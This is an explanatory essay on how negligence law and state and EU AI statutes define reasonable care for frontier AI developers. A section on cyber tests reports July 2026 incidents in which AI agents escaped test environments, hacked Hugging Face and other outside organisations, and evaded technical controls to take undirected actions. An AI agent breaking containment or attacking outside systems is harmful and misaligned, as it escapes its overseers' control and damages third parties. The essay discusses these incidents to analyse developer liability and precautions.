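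OpenAI has argued in several cases that it could not have foreseen what users would do. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in the case over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, the company blamed any harm partly on his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. The argument about duty has some support in older law, because courts usually don't require a person to prevent someone else's crime unless that person had a special relationship with the criminal or increased the danger.

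OpenAI had more warning before the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content, but a second account stayed active, and the company did not tell the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The ban makes a general claim of ignorance less persuasive, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI should have foreseen the shooting, since the company might ban many people who never hurt anyone. A US judge has ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, with some redactions. In November 2026 the parties were still arguing about whether the lawsuit over the shooting belonged in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026).

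No jury appears to have decided a negligence claim against a frontier AI developer. The closest verdicts concern social media. In 2026 juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles found against Meta over harm to children, and Meta is appealing both verdicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). In June the Los Angeles trial judge upheld the verdict against Meta and YouTube, reasoning that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts similar arguments about design in lawsuits against AI companies. These verdicts suggest that juries are willing to judge a technology company's design choices, but they give little guidance on which choices a chatbot maker should have made.

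Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October. Developers may eventually learn from these and earlier cases how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. They will learn much less about preventing a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because the danger, the victims and the available precautions are all different.

The nonprofits' November lawsuit concerns catastrophic risk, but they sued under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, rather than bringing an ordinary negligence claim for damages. They ask the court to stop the companies from developing models more capable than their best existing ones. Even if the nonprofits win, the court might not explain how to develop such a model carefully.

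### A cyber test that can reach the internet

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computers. It lets a group of AI agents attack practice targets, but the test environment can also reach the live internet. The agents break into an outside company instead of attacking the practice targets.

The developer could have foreseen this general kind of accident before July 2026. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a developer that asked its model to write a computer worm, which then escaped the test environment and damaged millions of machines. They thought the developer could be liable for taking too few precautions. In their example, researchers asked for the worm, whereas nobody asked the agents to attack an outsider. But Choi notes that a defendant needn't foresee exactly how an injury will happen, as long as it should have foreseen the general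 nature of the harm.

The example became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Athrappully, OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in August and wrote that agents could now get around technical controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

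Some invented figures show how these disclosures affect the duty of care. Suppose an attack on an outside company would cause $50 million of harm. Before July, a developer might have estimated a 0.1% chance of an attack during a series of tests with internet access, and a 0.01% chance without it. Cutting the connection would prevent $45,000 of expected harm. If cutting it cost $20,000, reasonable care required the developer to do so even before the disclosures.

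The developer could spend another $300,000 on outside experts to check the isolation and staff to watch every test. By its earlier estimate, these measures could prevent at most $5,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave them out.

After July, a developer has to take seriously the possibility that agents will break out of an environment meant to contain them. If it now estimates a 1% chance of an attack with the connection cut, and the extra measures would reduce that to 0.2%, those measures would prevent $400,000 of expected harm. The developer therefore has to pay for them, although the legal test hasn't changed.

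But if the real risk with the connection cut is only 0.1%, the extra measures can prevent at most $50,000 of harm, and the developer may still leave them out. A few public incidents prove that the danger is real, but they don't establish which estimate is right. Testing in an isolated copy of the internet could also cause the developer to miss a dangerous capability that a more realistic test would have found, because a model may behave differently there.

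Frontier developers can no longer credibly claim to be unaware that agents may attack real systems during a test, or that a test environment may fail to contain them. A company that has already had such an accident has even less excuse, as Wyndham did after its second break-in. At a minimum, a careful developer would check that the environment is isolated before a test, watch the agents during it, and be able to stop them quickly.

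The developer would also struggle to blame the model. Choi thought it "much less persuasive" to treat an AI system as an independent actor that relieves its developer of responsibility. The nonprofits' complaint cites a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Even so, a hacked company that lost only profits might recover nothing, because many courts don't award damages for purely economic losses in negligence cases.

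### Required, disputed and unknown

No court has approved the following list, so "clearly required" means a developer that skipped the practice would very probably lose an argument about reasonable care.

| Practice | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new frontier model for severe risks before release | Clearly required | Leading developers already do it, and they publicly acknowledge the risks |
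| Limit who can copy the weights of a dangerous model | Clearly required | The danger of theft is obvious, and basic access controls are cheap |
| Isolate and monitor dangerous cyber tests | Clearly required | The July 2026 disclosures put every developer on notice |
| Have a plan for responding to serious incidents | Clearly required | Accidents have happened, and a plan costs little |
| Report a dangerous user to the police | Disputed | OpenAI denies a duty to warn in the Florida case, and warnings about users vary greatly in strength |
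| Apply stronger safeguards at a particular level of capability | Disputed | Frameworks use different thresholds and track different risks |
| Pause training or delay release until safeguards catch up | Disputed | Companies make different promises and allow for competition |
| Run enough tests to rule out a dangerous capability | Unknown | Nobody has established how much testing that takes |
| Choose the safeguards that best reduce catastrophic risk | Unknown | Such accidents are too rare to measure the effect |

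The dispute over pausing may change soonest. OpenAI told reporters in autumn 2026 that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Someone suing a rival could cite the pause as proof that stopping is possible, much as Hand pointed to the one tug line that supplied radios. But a long pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, whereas a radio was cheap. And OpenAI paused after accidents involving its own agents, so its decision doesn't show that a rival without such accidents has to do the same.

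## How have AI laws and bills worded the duty?

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required frontier AI developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. The frontier AI laws that states have passed since then mostly do not specify how careful a developer must be. They require a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. A developer can tell fairly easily what such a law requires, partly because it can write rules that require little. No court appears to have ruled on whether any of these laws is too vague.

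### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

California lawmakers softened the main test in SB 1047 twice. At first, a developer could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. A marked-up draft from the California Legislature replaced those words with "provide reasonable assurance". In June 2024 an Assembly committee removed the exemption but kept "reasonable assurance" as the test for a developer's safety plan, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).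 The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required "reasonable care" instead.

The June version required a plan with specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. Meeting that standard depended on how much the developer knew about its model. If no reliable test existed for whether a model would deceive its developer, no honest developer could have written the plan, and without a plan it could not have started training. The final version required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk, which depends on what the developer does. A developer could meet that standard by using the best tests available, although it might still be careless to release a model after inconclusive results.

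The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" also gave developers a more familiar standard, since reasonable care has a settled common-law meaning. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, and judges had no line of cases applying it to dangerous technology.

But the June version would have given developers one kind of notice that the final bill lacked. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill required an annual audit but no certificate before release, so a developer might have launched a model months before an auditor told it that its precautions fell short.

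### What SB 1047 required before any harm

Before it started training a model, a developer had to:

- put reasonable protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut the model down promptly and completely;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, follow it as written and review it every year;
- take reasonable care to add any other appropriate measures against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

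Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Some of these duties were rules. A developer can check whether it reported an incident within 72 hours without asking what a reasonable firm would do. The protocol was only partly a rule, because the developer chose its contents but had to state them objectively enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether it had complied. The chosen protections also had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. The disclosure laws that followed SB 1047 kept the idea of a published plan but dropped the reasonable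 care requirement.

The bill also flatly prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The prohibition didn't mention care. Under a literal reading, a developer could test its model thoroughly, conclude in good faith that the risk was small, and still break the law if a court later judged the risk unreasonable. A court might have avoided that result by considering only what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill didn't require this.

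"Mass casualties" was also unclear because the bill didn't give a number. A developer couldn't tell whether an attack that killed twenty people would count. Later laws specified a number. California's SB 53, for example, refers to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

### How a court would have judged the developer's care

SB 1047 listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

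1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting and managing the risk.

A developer could check in advance whether it was following its own protocol. It could also compare itself with its rivals, since the bill required all of them to publish their protocols. That comparison would have made industry custom part of the statute, with about the weight Judge Hand gave it in the tugboat case. The other two considerations gave much less notice, because a developer told to do high-quality work still has to find out what quality a court expects.

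The list left out the cost of precautions, which is half of Hand's test. A court could still have considered cost, because the text did not make the list exhaustive. But the list would not have helped a developer decide whether a $30 million safeguard was worth buying.

Audits could have filled some of the gaps. The annual auditor would have had to assess compliance with the whole section, including the duties of reasonable care, and identify any failures. An auditor might have written, for example, that a developer should limit access to its model weights to fifty people, which is the kind of specific measure that the FTC's order against LabMD lacked. But the auditor's opinion would not have bound the attorney general, who could still have sued a developer with a clean report.

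The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $150 million, the maximum would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The attorney general could seek penalties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill listed injunctions separately, without that condition, so the attorney general could apparently have asked a court to order a developer to fix its safeguards before anyone was hurt.

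### Would developers have known what to do?

Supporters argued that the bill required little that was new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* described existing state law, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the change to "reasonable care" partly by arguing that courts had centuries of experience with that standard.

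In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, arguing that the methods and standards for testing AI safety were too immature to support its requirements. The bill required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST, but nobody had yet written the guidance developers would need.

The supporters were right that the duty was familiar and that a developer which ran no tests would have had no excuse. But as the opponents said, it was much harder to know how much care was enough, as it is in data security. For example, a developer can't learn from centuries of negligence cases how many attempts to give a model on a test of weapons knowledge.

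The fixed threshold for covered models raised a different notice problem. Critics quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that a threshold based on computing power could become obsolete, capturing routine models and missing dangerous ones that took less computing power to train. They wanted regulators to be able to use other measures, which might have made the law's coverage more sensible. But a developer can count operations before training starts, when it often can't yet predict how dangerous the finished model will be.

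Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court ever reviewed its wording. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected to a solution that was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, not to vagueness.

### Colorado's duty and its presumption

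Colorado put a duty of reasonable care for AI developers into law, but to prevent discrimination rather than catastrophes. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered developers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. These developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination".

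The law gave developers more help than SB 1047 would have. If a developer complied with the law's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general adopted, it gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in any case the attorney general brought. Most of those requirements concerned information. A developer had to give its business customers documents about the system's training data, limits and testing for bias, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and report any discrimination it discovered.

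Colorado's presumption helped developers that complied. If a company that sold hiring software had supplied all the required documents, the attorney general would still have had to prove that it was careless, perhaps by showing that it knew the software marked down applicants over fifty. A British approved code of practice, by contrast, mainly helps the prosecutor, because an employer that ignores it has to justify itself.

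It gave clearer notice about paperwork than about discrimination. A developer could look up which documents to supply, but the documents didn't specify how large a difference between groups of applicants was acceptable. The developer could at least measure that difference before selling its software, and find, for example, that the software recommended 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants with similar qualifications. A frontier developer has no comparable way to count catastrophes in advance.

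### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026, almost three months before the Colorado AI Act was due to take effect. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated free speech, interfered with interstate commerce, denied equal protection and was unconstitutionally vague.

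xAI argued that the law was vague because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. The company also argued that the vagueness invited arbitrary enforcement, because only the attorney general could enforce the law. These examples concern what the law covered and which harm it addressed. They don't include "reasonable care", and a court could have found one of them too vague without casting doubt on the standard of care.

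The claim looked weak on two of the three terms because the statute defined them. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination referred to *unlawful* differences in treatment or impact, which pointed companies to decades of existing discrimination law. The third term, "historical discrimination", was more open to attack. The law exempted systems that companies used to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", and a company relying on the exemption would have had to guess how far back the history went. xAI would also have faced the strict test for facial challenges in *Hoffman Estates*, because it sued before anyone enforced the law.

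Two weeks after xAI sued, the Justice Department asked to join the case. Its complaint alleged that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, and the court let the department join, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation. The department objected to the law's diversity exemption. That claim concerned whom the state may favour, so a victory on it would not have settled whether developers had fair notice.

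All three parties then asked the court to suspend the case because Colorado's legislature might replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request. His order protected companies from investigations and penalties for anything they did up to fourteen days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. HR Dive reports that xAI was to file an injunction motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of a new law or rule.

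Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which is narrower and focuses on automated systems that make consequential decisions, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on xAI's vagueness claim, so the case is not evidence of whether a duty of reasonable care is constitutional. It is some evidence that such a duty is politically hard to keep in force, since Polis expressed reservations the day he signed the original law, and xAI quoted them in its complaint.

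### New York drops "unreasonable risk"

The Carnegie Endowment explains that after SB 1047 failed, states moved from liability towards disclosure, partly in response to the controversy over the bill. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed direction while it was being enacted.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This prohibition, which is close to the flat one in SB 1047, depended on the model's risk, regardless of what the developer had promised or how hard it had tried. The attorney general could have sued before a disaster, but would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The government could do that with hundreds of reported failures in the case about General Motors' truck wheels, but a new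 AI model has no such record on the day of its release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and no longer prohibits deployment because of an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

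This change gave developers clearer notice, because it is much easier to tell whether a company published a framework than whether its model was too dangerous. It also deprived the public of a legal basis for stopping a release. Under the original bill, the attorney general could have sued a developer that openly admitted a high risk and released its model anyway, but that developer may comply with the amended Act if it admits the risk honestly and its framework permits the release.

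### California makes developers keep their promises

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each has to publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it:

- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
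- decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability;
- reduces catastrophic risks and checks whether its safeguards work;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages the risks of using its own models inside the company.

The developer must comply with the framework, publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

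Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for ten working days before release. If the developer releases a model after six days of testing, the attorney general only has to prove how long the tests lasted. The court doesn't need to hear experts on whether six days was enough, and the developer can't claim that it lacked notice of the ten-day requirement.

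This works only if the promise is specific. If a framework promised "appropriate" testing, the developer could hardly complain that it had no notice of its own words, but a judge would have to decide what was appropriate without any help from the framework. The same difficulty led the Eleventh Circuit to reject the FTC's order against LabMD. The ban on false statements also involves a judgment of reasonableness, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

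*California SB 53* (2025) recognised that disclosure would not be enough by itself, and it includes a finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding imposes no duty, so the attorney general can't fine a developer for ignoring it. But ordinary negligence law still applies in California, and someone injured by a model could cite the finding to argue that the danger was foreseeable.

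Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It resembles California's law but adds annual audits by independent third parties, the first such requirement in any state, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

| Law or bill | Main safety duty | Who decides how much is enough | What happened |
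|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | A court, with four considerations to guide it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | A court, with a presumption for developers that followed the specific requirements | Replaced by SB 26-189 |
| New York RAISE bill, June 2025 | Don't deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | A court | Amendments removed the prohibition |
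| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework | Mostly the developer | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | Mostly the developer | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework, with annual audits | Mostly the developer | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |

### Can a developer write itself an easy standard?

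One objection to these laws is that they let a developer promise very little. In a July 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that a draft of SB 53 did not "prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. The final law requires more detail about capability thresholds, but each developer still chooses its own.

A law that punishes only broken promises can penalise a firm for promising more than its rival. One developer might promise not to release a model until outside testers have finished, while its rival promises only to consider the testers' findings. If both release their models a week before the tests end, only the first has broken the law, although both took the same risk. This gives the first developer a reason to weaken its framework.

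The developer would be free to take that advice. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but doesn't need anyone's permission. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, which shows that companies do withdraw important commitments.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a weak framework will embarrass the company that publishes it. Researchers can compare frameworks, as METR already does, and journalists, investors and employees can ask why one company promises less than another. This argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that frameworks became stricter because the law made them public. Publicity also gives companies a reason to be vague, because critics and prosecutors can use a specific promise against them.

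Publicity probably has more effect through negligence law. If one developer publishes a safeguard and uses it without much trouble, an injured person can cite it against a rival that didn't use it. Published frameworks also make it easier for outsiders to see industry custom. Over several years, disclosure laws could therefore make a general duty of reasonable care more definite, although they don't impose that duty themselves. But a court would use this evidence only after someone had been hurt and sued.

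Another objection is that nobody may notice when a developer breaks its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the ten-day test example, an outsider might never learn that the biologists had only six days unless one of them spoke up. The maximum penalty of $1 million may not deter much either, since it is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face the full duties.

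An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

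Illinois's audits should catch more broken promises, but they will do less about weak promises. An auditor who checks compliance with a framework could truthfully report that the developer considered the testers' findings, as it had promised, and then released the model without waiting for the testers. The auditors in SB 1047 would have had a harder job with more effect on safety, because they would have had to assess whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They would also have needed some agreed idea of what reasonable care meant, a problem that disclosure laws were designed to postpone.

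### The record so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have a record, and that record is short. The main argument for the law is that it produces information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that legislators may entrench bad policies if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be better informed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

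These are good reasons to start with disclosure, but they don't show that developers have become more careful. During the law's first year, AI models broke into outside companies' systems, so publishing a framework was not enough to prevent the kind of accident that a reasonably careful developer should now expect. This doesn't prove that the law failed, because it was not designed to dictate how developers isolate their tests, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

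On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, Mondaq reports. OpenAI also endorsed the bill. A company that operates in all three states has a reason to prefer one set of commitments, and similar laws make it easier for outsiders to compare its commitments with its rivals'.

Important parts of California's law remain unsettled. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state still had to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. They also thought California needed to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems and ensure it received enough information about serious incidents. The level of detail matters most for notice. If California required specific commitments, a developer could no longer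 rely on a vague word such as "appropriate", and the attorney general could check whether it had done what it promised. But a developer could still comply by making specific commitments that required very little of it.

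## Can codes, safe harbours and outside verifiers say what is enough?

Legislators can keep a general duty of reasonable care and add a code, a safe harbour or an outside verifier to show developers how to satisfy it. These devices work well for steps that a developer can easily check, such as reporting an accident on time. But the main examples so far do not settle how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. They also differ in what a developer gains by complying, from complete protection against lawsuits to one piece of evidence among many.

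### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places open-ended duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

"Adequate" is about as vague as "reasonable", so Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts drafted the first one over about nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer has to:

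- write a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
- analyse systemic risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand;
- add safeguards and protect the model from theft;
- send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model;
- report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

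Some of the code's requirements are precise. For example, a developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can't use the code to find out whether a 0.1% chance of a disaster is too high.

Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that follow it can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, but this does not give them a legal presumption of compliance. Under the Act, they get that presumption only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission can also take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

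A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidance, the Commission suggests that such a developer compare its own measures with those in the code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. The code therefore gives notice even to companies that reject it, such as Meta. A British approved code of practice works similarly, but the regulator also assures employers that following the code is enough.

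### The Texas presumption

The AI law that Texas passed in 2025 includes several safe harbours, including a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", according to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Everyone in Texas gets this presumption automatically, whereas developers in Colorado would have had to follow specific requirements to get theirs.

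The Texas presumption probably has little effect, because the chapter doesn't impose a duty of reasonable care. Most of its prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a developer may not build a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide. Carelessness alone doesn't break that rule, and a presumption that the developer was careful doesn't help if it acted intentionally.

Under the Texas law, a defendant also avoids liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of several ways, including testing and feedback. An internal review counts too, if the defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile is a companion to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The profile applies these functions to systems such as chatbots.

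Law firms disagree about what the Texas safe harbour covers, which undermines the certainty it is meant to provide. DLA Piper (2025) describes substantial compliance with a framework as a separate safe harbour. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the protection as covering only violations that a company discovers itself. If a company follows the NIST profile but first learns of a violation from the attorney general, it would escape liability only on DLA Piper's reading. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's reading fits the wording better because the reference to NIST appears in a list of ways to discover a violation.

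Even on the broader reading, a developer would struggle to know whether it qualified. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two companies could follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. The Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so the law stays current without an amendment. But it gives companies no time to adapt to a new version, whereas Ohio's data security law gives them a year.

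The most useful notice in the Texas law comes from its procedure. The attorney general has to write to a company, identify the provisions it has allegedly broken, and wait 60 days before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies, the attorney general can't sue. This works well for a missing disclosure, but not for harm that can't be undone in 60 days, such as a mass poisoning. These protections apply only to the attorney general's cases under the chapter, so they wouldn't stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

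### Immunity in return for publishing

Illinois considered a much stronger protection. Under SB 3444, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it:

1. did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
2. had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
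3. had published a transparency report when it released the model.

A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it.

These conditions gave a developer good notice of how to obtain immunity, but not of how to be safe. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum for any of them. A developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could comply by stating that it would use none.

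SB 3444 would have protected developers that were careless but not reckless. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. A reasonable developer would buy it, because it would prevent $40 million of expected harm. Under the bill, a developer that carelessly underestimated the risk and left the safeguard out would have owed the victims nothing, provided it had published its documents and followed its protocol.

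The immunity also had a strange threshold. If a developer's carelessness led to a chemical attack that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but they could not if it killed 100. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would instead make developers strictly liable once a catastrophe killed 100 people.

A developer with a similar protocol could also have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Signing the European code could therefore have given a developer immunity in Illinois, though it gives none in Europe. The clause required the developer to agree to be bound but did not separately require it to show that it had complied.

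OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It had gone no further by mid-June. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the disclosure law with annual audits.

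### Why the legal effect matters more than the label

"Safe harbour" can mean several different protections. Suppose a developer runs every test in a recognised code. Two months before it releases its model, researchers publish a cheap new test that would have revealed a dangerous capability. The developer doesn't run it, and a criminal later uses the model to hurt people.

| Effect of following the code | Can victims win by proving that a careful developer would have run the new test? | Example |
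|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No | Illinois SB 3444 |
| Complete affirmative defence | No, if the developer proves that it followed the code | Ohio's data security law |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | Yes | Colorado's original AI law, in cases brought by the attorney general |
| Relevant evidence | Yes, though the court will consider the code | California SB 813 |

Immunity and a complete affirmative defence can lead to the same result. In practice, they differ mainly in who has to prove that the developer met the conditions, and in whether a judge can end the case before an expensive trial. SB 3444 didn't specify who had the burden of proof on recklessness, and that burden could easily have decided a case.

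A rebuttable presumption that a developer was careful may change nothing, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption matters more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if it runs against a developer that ignored the code, as it does for British employers.

Fair notice matters more for penalties than for compensation, so a legislature could protect developers that follow a code from penalties while still letting victims sue them. That would solve most of the fair notice problem without giving developers immunity for carelessness.

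### Private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies should set the standard. A government would authorise several of them, and each developer could choose whether to join one. The body would check that the developer met a "heightened standard of care". In return, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse of its models.

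The proposal resembles the "regulatory markets" of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, a government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best way to achieve those results. The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, while Ball would offer them legal protection for joining.

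Ball first defends this protection by pointing to the weaknesses of lawsuits. Nearly all tort cases are settled or dismissed, so they produce few precedents, and he estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money. If the rules for frontier AI came from lawsuits, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. He worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month.

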